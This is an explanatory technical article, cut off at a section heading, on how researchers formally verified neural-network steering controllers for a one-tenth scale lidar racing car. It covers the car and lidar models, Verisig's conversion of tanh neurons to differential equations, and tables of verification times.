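# Verifying a lidar-based neural steering controller on a one-tenth scale racing car

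## The car, the hallway and what a closed-loop proof claims

In 2019 and 2020, six researchers at the University of Pennsylvania trained small neural networks to steer a one-tenth scale racing car down a hallway, tried to prove mathematically that the car would keep clear of the walls, and then tested the same networks on the real car. They wanted to find the limits of existing proof tools and learn under what conditions a proof about a model carries over to the physical car (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020, *Case Study*).

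Engineers call this kind of proof closed-loop verification. It covers the controller and the plant running together over time. Here the controller is the trained network, and the plant is everything the controller acts on and senses, which means the car's motion and the hallway around it. Such proofs are of interest because a slight change in a neural network's input can drastically change its output, and nobody can find all the bad inputs by trying them one at a time.

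### The car and one round of its control loop

The car is an F1/10 (also written F1TENTH), an open design for a one-tenth scale autonomous racing car. O'Kelly, Abbas and colleagues (2019) presented it in *F1/10* as an affordable substitute for full-size autonomous vehicles, which most researchers can't get and which are expensive and dangerous to test at their limits. The University of Pennsylvania started the project with the University of Virginia and the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, and by 2019 some 20 institutions were using the car. It has a four-wheel-drive Traxxas model-car chassis with a top speed of 40 mph (about 18 metres per second). A plastic plate on top carries an NVIDIA Jetson computer, cameras, a motion sensor and a lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The car takes a couple of hours to assemble. Teams race these cars autonomously at regular competitions.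 According to Charles, Maghsoumi and Fallah (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Racing*, the platform is now called RoboRacer and has much the same hardware.

Ivanov and colleagues simplified the racing problem. Their track is a hallway in which every turn is a 90-degree right turn, so the circuit is a square. The network receives only lidar readings, although the car has several other sensors in competition. The network controls only the steering. The throttle stays constant, which keeps the model of the car simple enough for a proof, and the car reaches a top speed of roughly 2.4 metres per second, about a seventh of the chassis's maximum.

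The loop starts with the lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of many fixed directions. Each reading is called a lidar ray, and the readings from one moment make up a lidar scan. A full scan has 1,081 rays, spaced a quarter of a degree apart and reaching 135 degrees to either side of the car's heading. The network takes a small selection of these rays (21 in most of the experiments) and returns a steering angle of at most 15 degrees to the left or right. The front wheels turn, the car moves forward along a new arc, and the lidar scans again from the new position a tenth of a second after the previous scan. At top speed, the car travels about 24 cm between scans.

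The network has no memory of earlier scans. The past affects it only through the car's position, which its own earlier steering angles have determined.

### Why a proof about the network alone falls short

Much of the earlier work on verifying neural networks analyzed the network outside the control loop. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the tool that later produced the F1/10 proofs, distinguishes two problems. The first is to prove a property of the network's outputs alone, given a range of inputs. The second is to prove a property of every state the whole system can reach from a given set of starting states, where the state includes the car's position.

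Suppose someone solved the first problem for the racing car and proved that whenever the rays show an opening on the right, the network steers as hard to the right as it can. With the front wheels at their 15-degree limit, the modelled car follows a circle with a radius of about 1.7 m. It clips the inside corner if it turns in too early and hits the far wall if it turns in too late. The network satisfies the property in both crashes, because the property concerns only steering angles. Whether a steering angle is safe also depends on the car's position, heading and speed at that moment and on all the angles that follow.

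The second difficulty is choosing which inputs to check. Only the scans the car will encounter matter, since an absurd steering command is harmless if the scan that triggers it never occurs in the hallway. But those scans depend on how the network steers, so the proof has to follow the whole loop, in which each scan determines the steering, the steering moves the car, and the car's new position determines the next scan. The tools for the first problem can't simply be extended to do this, because they work with piecewise-linear constraints (straight-line segments joined together) and the equations for a turning car aren't linear.

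### Following every possible car at once

Imagine a copy of the car at every permitted starting position. All the copies set off together, pass through one another without colliding, and steer by the same network, each using its own scans. From above they form a smear that moves down the hallway, swings round the corner and stretches or narrows on the way. The smear at any given moment is a picture of the reachable set: all the states the system can be in at that time, from any allowed starting state. (A state here includes the car's heading and speed as well as its position, so the picture leaves out two dimensions.)

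A closed-loop proof must cover every starting state in a chosen set, while a simulation follows the car from only one. Even ten thousand simulations leave infinitely many starting states unchecked. This is why Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, describe simulation as useful for catching faults but unable to guarantee their absence.

Computing it starts with a mathematical model, which for a machine like this is usually a hybrid system. A thermostat is the simplest example. The room's temperature changes smoothly, following one equation while the heater is on and another while it's off, and the heater switches on or off when the temperature crosses a threshold. In general, a hybrid system has a finite number of modes, equations for continuous motion within each mode, conditions under which it may switch modes, and rules for resetting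 the variables when it does. The racing car needs a hybrid model mainly because of its lidar. The formula for a ray's length depends on which wall the ray hits, so the model has to switch formulas as the car approaches the corner. If the smear is wide, the same ray may hit different walls for different copies, and the computation has to follow both cases.

For hybrid systems in general, no algorithm can always decide in a finite number of steps whether a given state is reachable. Tools therefore compute an overapproximation, a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state. In the picture, this is an outline that encloses every copy in the smear and may also include some empty floor.

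The outline still has to be in a form that a computer can store and advance in time, and the F1/10 proofs use Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. Ábrahám, in *Hybrid Systems*, gives the example of the exponential function e^x for x between −1 and 1. The straight line 1 + x is never off by more than 0.8, so a band extending 0.8 above and below it contains the whole curve. With the next term, x²/2, a margin of 0.3 is enough. More terms give a thinner band but take longer to compute.

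With a moving system the polynomial is in two kinds of variable, time and the starting state, and there is usually no formula for the true motion to compare it with. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, get round this by guessing the error and checking the guess:

1. They compute a polynomial that approximates the motion over a short time step.
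2. They guess an error interval, put the polynomial and the interval together through the equations of motion, and see what error comes out.
3. If the new error lies inside the guess, the guess is a valid bound. If it doesn't, they widen the guess and repeat.

In their worked example, the equation dx/dt = 1 + x², a guess of −1 to 1 produces the interval −0.6 to 0.82. This interval lies inside the guess, so both are valid bounds. The set at the end of each step becomes the starting set for the next, so the segments together cover the whole run. In *Flow*, the same three researchers, Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, turned the method into a program, Flow\*, which computes the segments up to a chosen time and checks whether any of them touches a set that the user has marked as unsafe. Verisig uses Flow\* for this part of the work.

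Each segment starts from the previous outline, including any floor the car can't reach, so the excess area tends to build up over a run. Shorter time steps help, and so does dividing the starting range into slices and computing a tighter outline for each one. Ivanov and colleagues divided the starting range this way for the racing car.

### Why "not verified" doesn't mean "unsafe"

If the outline stays clear of the strip along the walls, every copy of the car inside it does too, and the modelled car is safe. If the outline touches the strip, some copy of the car may get that close to the wall, or the part of the outline touching the strip may contain no copies of the car. The overapproximation is not enough to tell which.

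The method can therefore prove that the car is safe but not that it is unsafe, however much of the unsafe strip the outline covers. Ivanov and colleagues ran into this limit repeatedly. When the tool couldn't establish the property "due to high uncertainty", they cut the starting range into thinner slices and tried again, but for some networks even very thin slices didn't help. Whether those networks are safe remains unknown. The failed proofs may well hint at trouble, since a network that reacts sharply to small changes in its input tends to make the outline grow faster.

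Showing that a controller is dangerous takes a different kind of evidence. One option is an underapproximation, a set that lies entirely inside the reachable set. If it touches the strip, some copy of the car reaches the strip. The more common option is to search for one starting state from which the system breaks its specification, which Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call falsification. This is easier than verification because the search needn't be exhaustive, and one crash in the model is enough. However, falsification can't prove that the controller is safe, because a search that finds no crash may have missed one.

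### The property, and what it depends on

Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove, for each network, that the modelled car never comes within 0.3 m of either wall during a 7-second run, from any starting position in a 20 cm wide range in the middle of the hallway. Seven seconds is 70 rounds of the control loop, long enough for the car to reach top speed before the corner, take the turn and get roughly to the middle of the next hallway. The model treats the car as a point at its centre of mass, and the front of the car is 0.225 m ahead of that point, so a car facing a wall head-on at the 0.3 m limit would have only about 7 cm to spare.

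When the tool succeeds on every slice of the starting range, the result is a theorem that holds without exception under narrow conditions. It doesn't cover a car that starts outside the 20 cm range or anything that happens after the seventh second, including the next corner. Although the track is a square, extending the proof to a second turn also requires showing that the car leaves the first turn in a state from which the second is safe.

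The theorem also depends on the equations for the car's motion. Ivanov and colleagues used a standard simplified model that tracks real cars reasonably well below 5 metres per second, and they fitted its constants to their own car. Even a small error in the model can take the real car outside the computed region. Althoff and colleagues point out that results of this kind hold in reality only if the model captures every behaviour of the real system, which requires deliberately including some uncertainty, such as uncertain inputs and parameters. The F1/10 equations include no such uncertainty. Each constant has a single value, and no term represents an uneven floor or a worn tyre. The width of the computed region comes from the spread of starting positions and the approximations in the computation, and does not allow for errors in the equations.

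The proof also assumes that every lidar ray returns the exact distance to the wall it points at, up to a range of 5 m. Real hallways have shiny surfaces that can deflect a ray, and the lidar then registers no obstacle in that direction. The model never produces such a scan, so the theorem doesn't cover how the network responds to one. Ivanov and colleagues attributed the real car's crashes to faulty lidar readings.

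## How the car's motion and its lidar readings were modelled

Before they could train or verify a network, Ivanov and colleagues needed a mathematical model of the car and the hallway, which they wrote in two parts. The first gives the car's motion for any steering angle, using five short equations from the standard literature on vehicles. The second, the observation model, gives the length of each lidar ray for any position and heading. It isn't much longer, but it causes most of the difficulty in the proofs.

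### The bicycle model

Ivanov and colleagues modelled the car's motion with the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one wheel on the car's midline and does the same with the rear wheels. It omits the forces on the tyres and the slight difference in direction between the front wheels when the car turns. They chose it because it has few constants and those are easy to measure on a real car.

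The state of the car consists of four numbers: its position x and y, its speed v and its heading θ. Two inputs act on it, the throttle u and the steering angle δ. The equations are:

- dx/dt = v cos(θ + β)
- dy/dt = v sin(θ + β)
- dv/dt = −c_a v + c_a c_m (u − c_h)
- dθ/dt = v cos(β) tan(δ) / (l_f + l_r)
- β = arctan( l_r tan(δ) / (l_f + l_r) )

The first two move the car at speed v in the direction θ + β. The slip angle β is the angle between the direction the car points in and the direction its centre of mass travels in, which differ in a turn because only the front wheels steer. The third equation governs the speed and the fourth the heading. The constants have these values:

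| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c_a | acceleration constant: how quickly the speed settles | 1.633 |
| c_m | motor constant: extra speed per unit of throttle | 0.2 |
| c_h | hysteresis constant: throttle needed before the car moves at all | 4 |
| l_f, l_r | distances from the centre of mass to the front and to the rear | 0.225 m each |
| u | throttle, constant | 16 |

The modelled car's top speed is the speed at which dv/dt is zero in the third equation, v = c_m (u − c_h) = 0.2 × (16 − 4) = 2.4 metres per second. Starting from rest, the car reaches 1.9 metres per second after one second and 2.3 after two.

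The fourth equation gives the tightest turn. When β is zero, the radius of the car's path is its speed divided by its rate of turning, and the speed cancels out, leaving (l_f + l_r) / tan δ. At the 15-degree steering limit this is 0.45 / 0.268, or about 1.7 m. At top speed and full lock, the heading changes by 82 degrees per second, or roughly 8 degrees between scans, so a quarter turn takes about 11 scans. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues later summarised the same model in *Verisig 2.0*, but printed 0.225 in the heading equation where the 2020 model has 0.45, which would halve the turning radius.

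### What the motion model leaves out

Ivanov and colleagues set the slip angle, β, to zero because its formula contains an arctangent, which Flow\*, the program that computes the reachable sets, doesn't support. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) give this reason in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. They also argue that the choice does little harm, since slip angles are typically small at low speed and they saw no significant loss of accuracy in the model's predictions.

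The argument about speed is weaker than it looks. In the fifth equation β depends on the steering angle and not on the speed, and at full lock it comes to 7.6 degrees. If two modelled cars start from the same spot and hold full lock through a quarter turn, one with the slip angle and one without, they finish about 0.3 m apart, as much as the whole safety margin at the wall. A network that gets a fresh scan every tenth of a second would correct much of this on the way, which may be why the difference didn't show up in practice. (Geometrically, dropping β is the same as following a point at the rear of the car instead of its centre of mass.)

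The constant throttle makes the proof easier. Because u is fixed, the speed equation depends only on the speed itself, so the speed follows one known curve from its starting value up to 2.4 metres per second, however the network steers. If all the imagined copies of the car start at the same speed, their speeds stay equal throughout, and only their positions and headings can spread out. However, the constant throttle also means that the car can't brake for a corner.

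In the model, the front wheels also turn instantly to their new angle at each scan and stay there until the next. The model omits both the time the network takes to compute its output and the time real steering takes to move.

### Which rays the model keeps

Ivanov and colleagues simplified the lidar in three ways. They capped its range at 5 m because they found their unit unreliable beyond that distance, so a ray that meets nothing within 5 m returns the value 5. They dropped the outermost 20 degrees on each side because of hardware problems, which left 230 degrees instead of 270. They also kept only 21 of the 1,081 rays in a full scan in most of the experiments, because the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with the number of rays.

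The 21 rays are spaced 11.5 degrees apart, from −115 to 115 degrees relative to the car's heading. At the 5 m limit, neighbouring rays are a metre apart, so a person could stand between them undetected. This matters much less in an empty hallway with flat walls, because a few distances are enough to locate the walls.

### The length of a ray

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), which reused the simulated car, gives the hallway's width as 1.5 m and the length of each side of the square as 20 m. A car on the midline is therefore 0.75 m from each wall.

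The shortest line from the car to a flat wall meets the wall at a right angle. Its direction is called the wall's normal, and its length is d. A ray that leaves the car at some angle to the normal is the longest side of a right-angled triangle, so its length is d divided by the cosine of that angle. Every formula in the observation model has this form, and only the choice of wall remains to be determined.

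Near a right turn there are four candidates:

- the left-hand wall of the hallway the car is in;
- the right-hand wall, which stops at the inner corner of the turn;
- the far wall, which the car would hit if it drove straight on, and which becomes the left-hand wall after the turn;
- the near wall of the next hallway, which starts at the inner corner and becomes the right-hand wall after the turn.

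Ivanov and colleagues divide the track into three regions according to how many of these walls the lidar can reach. The worst case is the middle region, the square where the two hallways meet, because both faces of the inner corner are in view there and the lidar can reach all four walls. Before the turn, the corner hides the near wall of the next hallway. Once the car is well into the next hallway, the corner hides the right-hand wall of the old one. The formulas for these two regions are special cases with fewer walls.

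To find the right wall, the model compares the direction of the ray with the directions of two corners. Let α be the angle of a ray relative to the car's heading, and measure the heading θ from the direction of the hallway, so that θ is zero when the car points straight at the far wall and negative when it has turned to the right. The ray then points in the direction φ = θ + α. Let θ_l be the direction from the car to the outer corner on the left, where the left-hand and far walls meet, and θ_r the direction to the inner corner on the right. With d_r, d_b, d_t and d_l for the shortest distances to the four walls (extended as straight lines where necessary), the reading in the middle region is:

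| Wall | The ray hits it if | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| right-hand wall | φ ≤ θ_r | d_r / cos(90° + φ) |
| near wall of the next hallway | θ_r < φ ≤ −90° | d_b / cos(180° + φ) |
| far wall | −90° < φ ≤ θ_l | d_t / cos(φ) |
| left-hand wall | φ > θ_l | d_l / cos(90° − φ) |

The distances and both corner angles follow from the car's position, so position and heading determine the whole scan. If φ falls outside −180 to 180 degrees, the model adds or subtracts 360. For example, when the car has finished its right turn, its heading is −90 degrees and its rightmost ray points at −205 degrees, which is the same direction as 155. Without the correction, the first line of the table would assign that ray to the wrong wall.

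For example, if the car is at the centre of the corner square, halfway through its turn, with a heading of −45 degrees, all four distances are 0.75 m. The outer corner lies at 45 degrees and the inner corner at −135. The 21 rays point in directions from −160 to 70 degrees. Three of them hit the old right-hand wall, four the near wall of the next hallway, eleven the far wall and three the left-hand wall. The ray at −160 degrees is 0.75 / cos 70°, or 2.2 m, long. The ray at −91 degrees runs almost straight down the next hallway, so the formula gives a length of 43 m, but the lidar returns 5 m.

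### Why the sensor is hybrid and the car is not

The four formulas in the table make the model hybrid. The motion alone would need only one mode, because the same five equations hold at every point of the track. In 2020, a forum user, ttj, proposed the car as a shared test problem for verification tools (*2020 Benchmark Proposal*), and another user asked for a simpler version that was continuous instead of hybrid. Ivanov replied that the motion was already continuous, but that the lidar model "will always be hybrid by definition". Avoiding a hybrid model would require removing the lidar and giving the controller the car's position directly. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls the four-wall formula the canonical lidar model.

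In the example above, one ray points at −137 degrees, 2 degrees past the inner corner. If the car's heading were 3 degrees further to the left, this ray would hit the near wall of the next hallway instead, and the model would switch from the first line of the table to the second. The 5 m cap adds another switch, from a cosine formula to a constant.

### Rays that run almost along a wall

Even when there is no doubt about the wall, some rays are much harder to bound than others. Suppose the car is 0.75 m from a wall and its heading is uncertain by one degree. A ray 45 degrees from the wall's normal is 0.75 / cos 45° = 1.06 m long, and at 46 degrees it is 1.08 m long, so the reading is uncertain by about 2 cm. For a ray 80 degrees from the normal, which runs nearly parallel to the wall, a one-degree change increases the reading from 4.32 to 4.79 m, or by about 48 cm.

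Dividing by a cosine causes this because the cosine approaches zero as the ray becomes parallel to the wall. The division also magnifies uncertainty about the car's position. Moving the car 1 cm closer to the wall shortens the 45-degree ray by 1.4 cm and the 80-degree ray by 5.8 cm.

The 5 m cap happens to limit how much the readings vary with the car's heading. At 0.75 m from the wall, any ray that stays more than about 81 degrees from the wall's normal is out of range and returns exactly 5 m, however the heading varies. Rays just under that angle are the most sensitive to heading, and in a long straight hallway a car nearly always has some of them on one side or the other.

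The lidar readings go directly into the network, so the proof has to bound the steering angle for every scan possible from the car's range of positions and headings. A half-metre interval on one reading can widen the range of possible steering angles, which widens the range of headings at the next scan. This effect is smaller if the network gives little weight to the long rays.

### Rays near a corner, and where paths come from

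The inner corner creates a more abrupt problem, because the lidar reading jumps there without passing through the values in between. When the car is on the midline of the first hallway, 2 m short of the inner corner and facing straight ahead, the far wall is 3.5 m in front of it and the corner is 20.6 degrees to the right. A ray at 21 degrees to the right hits the right-hand wall just before it ends, at a distance of 2.1 m. A ray at 20 degrees passes the corner and hits the far wall, 3.7 m away, so a change of one degree changes the reading by 1.6 m. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), which also models a one-tenth scale car with lidar, mentions this sensitivity as a reason why it is hard for a neural network alone to work out the car's position from a scan.

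If the single car is replaced by a row of copies spanning 1 cm, all facing the same way, the corner lies at 20.7 degrees for the leftmost copy and 20.4 for the rightmost. A ray at 20.5 degrees then hits the right-hand wall for some copies and the far wall for the rest. The tool splits the set into these two groups and from then on computes the readings, steering angles and outline of each separately. A single interval from 2.1 to 3.7 m would cover both outcomes, but almost all of the readings in it are ones that no copy receives, so the resulting bound on the steering would be very loose.

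Each combination of such choices is a path, and Ivanov and colleagues point out that each path must be verified separately. If two rays are in doubt at different corners, there may be four combinations to follow. Several neighbouring rays in doubt at the same corner produce fewer combinations than independent rays would, because the rays fan out in order, so if one clears the inner corner, all those further to the left do too. Repeated splitting is the bigger problem, because the car scans ten times a second and every path can split again at the next scan. If every path split in two at ten successive scans, one path would become 1,024. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) describes the same growth on longer tracks and reports more splitting in sharper turns, where the open space is larger.

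The corner example also shows why the number of rays matters so much. Across that 1 cm row of cars, the direction of the corner varies by about a quarter of a degree. Rays in the reduced scan are 11.5 degrees apart, so the chance that one falls within that quarter of a degree is roughly 1 in 46 in any one scan. Rays in the full scan are a quarter of a degree apart, so one would nearly always fall within it while the corner was in view. With 21 rays and thin slices of the starting range, the 2020 proofs averaged between one and about three paths per slice.

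### An earlier lidar model, for a robot that doesn't turn

Before Ivanov and colleagues, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) verified a neural network that steers a robot by lidar, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*. The robot moves among polytopic obstacles, which on a flat floor means obstacles with straight edges. Its lidar always points the same way, and their example is a drone that flies in any direction while keeping its nose at a constant angle.

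With the heading fixed, they could work out in advance which edge each beam hits. From every corner of every obstacle, they drew lines backwards along each laser beam's direction until the lines met another obstacle. These lines divide the floor into regions, and a given beam hits the same edge from anywhere within a region. Because the beam's direction is also fixed, the cosine in d / cos φ is constant, and the point where the beam lands is an affine function of the robot's position (a constant matrix times the position, plus a constant).

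Sun and colleagues then replaced the robot with a finite abstraction, a model with a limited number of states that each represent a region of possible robot states. They began by allowing moves from every state to every other, and deleted a move whenever a solver proved that the network could never produce it. They marked the states that overlap an obstacle as unsafe. They then marked any state from which the robot might reach an unsafe one, and repeated this step until there were no more states to mark, at which point the remaining states were safe.

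The method used by Sun and colleagues gives more than the racing-car proof in some respects. It finds the safe starting positions instead of checking a range chosen beforehand, and its guarantee has no time limit, whereas the F1/10 proof covers only 7 seconds. Its regions are also constructed so that there is never doubt about which of two walls a beam hits. However, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of beams and obstacle corners. To limit this number, Sun and colleagues first used a coarser map based on a few of the beams and refined it only where necessary.

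The construction breaks down when the car turns. The lines that separate the regions run along the beams, which rotate with the car by up to 8 degrees between scans, so the regions would have to divide up positions and headings together instead of just the floor. Even inside such a region the readings would not be affine, because the angle inside the cosine varies, which brings in the half-metre uncertainty of the nearly parallel rays. Sun and colleagues also assume that the robot's next state is a linear function of its present state and the control input, or that a change of variables can make it so, whereas the car's position depends on its speed multiplied by the cosine of a heading that the network keeps changing.

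## The 2020 proofs with Verisig

Ivanov and colleagues trained neural networks to steer in a simulator built from their equations for the car and its lidar. They then gave the same equations and each trained network to the proof tool Verisig to check whether the modelled car could ever come within 0.3 m of a wall. Of the 16 networks they trained, 12 read 21 lidar rays, and Verisig proved for 10 of those 12 that the modelled car could never come that close.

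### Training the controllers

The networks are small and share one layout. The lidar readings feed a first hidden layer of neurons, that layer feeds a second, and the second feeds a single output neuron. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant offset, and applies the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Multiplying the output neuron's value by 15 gives a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees. Half of the 21-ray networks have 64 neurons in each hidden layer, or 5,633 weights and offsets per network, and half have 128, or 19,457 per network.

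Ivanov and colleagues ruled out convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Such networks are easier to train on many inputs, but the proof tools of the time would have had to rewrite each convolutional layer as an ordinary layer with very many neurons.

The networks learned by reinforcement learning. In this method, a training program tries out steering angles in the simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts the weights to increase the total. Ivanov and colleagues used two algorithms:

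- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains an actor network, which chooses the steering angle, alongside a critic network, which estimates how much reward will follow, and shifts the actor towards angles that the critic rates more highly.
- TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) does the same with two critics and relies on the lower of their two estimates, which makes training more stable.

After training, only the actor drives the car. For the 21-ray scan, the researchers trained three networks for each combination of algorithm and width to see how repeatable the results were. They also tried a third algorithm, but it produced no good controllers.

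The reward for one step of the control loop, with the steering angle δ in degrees, is

r = 10 − 0.05 δ²

and a crash brings −100. The car therefore earns 10 points for every step it survives with the wheels straight. It earns 8.75 for a step at 5 degrees, and it loses 1.25 for a step at the full 15 degrees. The first term rewards safe driving. Ivanov and colleagues added the second to get smooth steering, which they expected to make the networks easier to verify, since sharp reactions to small changes in the scan make the computed outline grow faster.

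They switched the steering penalty off during turns so that training wouldn't get stuck in a local optimum, a poor strategy that beats every strategy close to it. That strategy was probably to drive straight into the far wall. A quarter turn at full lock takes about 11 scans, so the penalty would come to 124 points, more than the 100 for a crash. A network that hadn't yet learned to finish the turn would probably have scored better by not steering.

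The penalty encourages smoothness only indirectly, because it applies to the size of the steering angle rather than to how much the angle changes between scans. It also doesn't apply at the corner, where rays switch walls and the proof is hardest. Because all the networks had the same reward, the experiments can't show how much the penalty helped.

### A neuron as a differential equation

Flow\* tracks quantities that change over time according to differential equations. A trained network has no such quantities, since it takes in 21 numbers and returns one. In the paper that introduced Verisig, Ivanov and colleagues got around this by using the fact that the slope of tanh at any point depends only on its value there. Where tanh has the value g, its slope is 1 − g².

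To compute one neuron, let x be its weighted sum, including the offset, and introduce an artificial time t that runs from 0 to 1. The quantity g(t) = tanh(t·x) is 0 at the start. At the end it is tanh(x), which is the neuron's value. In between it obeys the equation

dg/dt = x (1 − g²)

and Flow\* can handle that. The same trick works for the sigmoid, a similar curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its equation is dg/dt = x g (1 − g), and g starts at 0.5. Verisig accepts only smooth functions like these two. This excludes ReLU, a very common choice in other networks, which replaces negative sums with zero and so has a kink.

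For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs, a 2 m ray with a weight of 0.4 and a 1 m ray with a weight of −0.2, and an offset of 0.1. The sum is x = 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. g starts at 0 and rises at an initial rate of 0.7, then slows down as it grows. It reaches 0.336 at t = 0.5 and 0.604, which is tanh(0.7), at t = 1.

A calculator gives that answer directly, so solving the differential equation is useful only when the input is a range. Suppose the first ray runs nearly parallel to a wall and its length could be anything from 2 to 2.5 m. Then x lies between 0.7 and 0.9. Flow\* treats x as an unknown constant in that range and follows all the resulting curves together, just as it follows all the copies of the car. The curves end between 0.604 and 0.716, so an uncertainty of 0.5 m in the ray's length becomes an uncertainty of about 0.11 in the neuron's output.

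How much the uncertainty in the input affects the neuron's value depends on the weights and on where x falls on the S-curve. With an offset of 2.1 instead of 0.1, x would lie between 2.7 and 2.9, where tanh is almost flat, and the neuron's value would lie between 0.991 and 0.994. With a weight of 4 instead of 0.4 on the first ray, the same half-metre of uncertainty would spread x over a range of 2 instead of 0.2.

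### From one neuron to the whole loop

Verisig applies the same step to a whole layer at a time:

1. It computes the weighted sum for every neuron in the first layer from the lidar readings, and sets each g and the artificial clock to 0.
2. All the g's in the layer evolve together until the clock reaches 1.
3. It multiplies the final values by the next layer's weights and adds the offsets, which gives the new sums. It then sets the g's and the clock back to 0.
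4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each remaining layer. The output neuron's value, times 15, is the steering angle.

This makes the network a hybrid system in which each layer is a mode and step 3 is the jump from one mode to the next. Every neuron needs two variables, one for g and one for its sum. The sum needs its own variable because step 3 overwrites the values used to compute it. Later layers reuse the variables of earlier ones, so a network with L layers of N neurons needs L + 1 modes, including one for setup, and 2N variables. The car's networks have two hidden layers and an output layer, so they need four modes and 128 or 256 variables, compared with four variables for the car's own state.

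Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the conversion with a network that has two inputs, two sigmoid neurons and one output. The first input, x₁, lies between 2 and 3, and the second, x₂, between 1 and 2. The first neuron applies the sigmoid to 0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.1, and the second to 0.1x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.2. The output is three times the first neuron's value plus five times the second's. All the weights are positive, so the smallest inputs give the smallest output, 5.69, and the largest inputs give the largest, 6.49. The converted system has three modes and reaches the same range. Checking only the smallest and largest inputs doesn't work for the car's networks, because when weights have mixed signs, a longer ray can raise one neuron's value and lower another's, and the output's extremes needn't occur at the inputs' extremes.

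Ivanov and colleagues proved that the converted system can reach exactly the values that the network can output, so the conversion adds no error and all the overapproximation comes from Flow\*. They also showed that, under mild conditions on the weights and inputs, an algorithm could in principle always settle questions about the outputs of a network with one hidden layer. For networks with two or more hidden layers, such as the car's controllers, they showed that this is possible if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory about exponentials, is true. Flow\* is not guaranteed to settle such questions, but they chose it because it handled larger systems than the alternatives.

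The plant was already a hybrid system, so Verisig can join it with the network's hybrid system into one. The joined system has two clocks. The clock for physical time runs while the car moves along its arc for a tenth of a second, then stops while the lidar modes compute the readings and the network modes turn them into a steering angle, before the car moves again.

Keeping everything in one system also preserves the connections between the readings. If the car is slightly further to the left, all the rays that hit the left-hand wall get shorter together. Giving the network 21 separate intervals would allow scans in which some of these rays are at their longest and others at their shortest, which no position of the car can produce. In their journal article of December 2020, Ivanov and colleagues warn that with this many inputs, separate intervals would vastly overestimate the range of outputs.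 The Taylor models in Flow\* avoid this because they express every reading as a function of the same starting position.

### What Verisig proved

For each controller, Ivanov and colleagues cut the 20 cm starting range into 40 slices of 0.5 cm and ran a separate proof for each slice. If the proof failed, they tried 0.2 cm slices (100 in total) and then 0.1 cm slices (200). They gave up on a controller if its verification was still unfinished after 10 hours on 0.1 cm slices. The figures here come from the final conference version. The results were different in the October 2019 preprint, where verification was unfinished for all three 128-neuron DDPG controllers.

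The paper reports average times per slice. Multiplying these by the number of slices gives the total in core-hours, where a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour. The network's share is the part of the running time spent on the network's modes.

| Controller | Slice width | Average time per slice | Network's share | Average paths per slice | Total core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
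| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 4,126 s | 9% | 1.32 | 115 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 5,652 s | 8% | 1.98 | 63 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 3 | not finished | | | | |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 16,758 s | 17% | 2.13 | 465 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 2 | 0.2 cm | 16,308 s | 17% | 1.48 | 453 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 3 | not finished | | | | |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 4,731 s | 12% | 2.20 | 53 |
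| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 8,094 s | 11% | 2.75 | 90 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 8,641 s | 8% | 2.73 | 96 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 22,994 s | 19% | 3.03 | 255 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 21,173 s | 19% | 2.90 | 235 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 13,573 s | 20% | 1.78 | 151 |

Seven of the ten verified controllers passed with 0.5 cm slices, and the other three passed only with 0.2 cm slices. Each proof covered seven seconds of driving and took between 53 and 465 core-hours. The ten proofs took nearly 2,000 core-hours in total, not counting the failed attempts with wider slices.

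Flow\* uses only one core at a time, but the slices are independent, so Ivanov and colleagues could run 80 of them at once on their 80-core machine. With every core busy, the ten proofs would have taken about a day. But a proof takes as long as its slowest slice, and running times vary widely between slices. In the journal article, they report that some of the 40 slices for one 64-neuron controller took more than a day with this version of Verisig, although no 64-neuron controller in the table averages more than 2.4 hours. They attribute this variation to the lidar model.

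The two unfinished proofs are harder to interpret. The overapproximation may have been too loose even with thin slices, or the proofs may have been too slow for the 10-hour limit, since the slices of one verified controller took 6.4 hours on average. Ivanov and colleagues report no starting position from which either controller comes too close to a wall in the model.

An earlier test of Verisig shows that a failed slice can be worth following up. The test used Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to roll up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove that the network always earned a reward of at least 90, but the proof failed for one slice at the edge of the starting range. When they simulated the car from the end of that slice, it earned only 88, so the property was false in this case.

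### How much of the time went on the network

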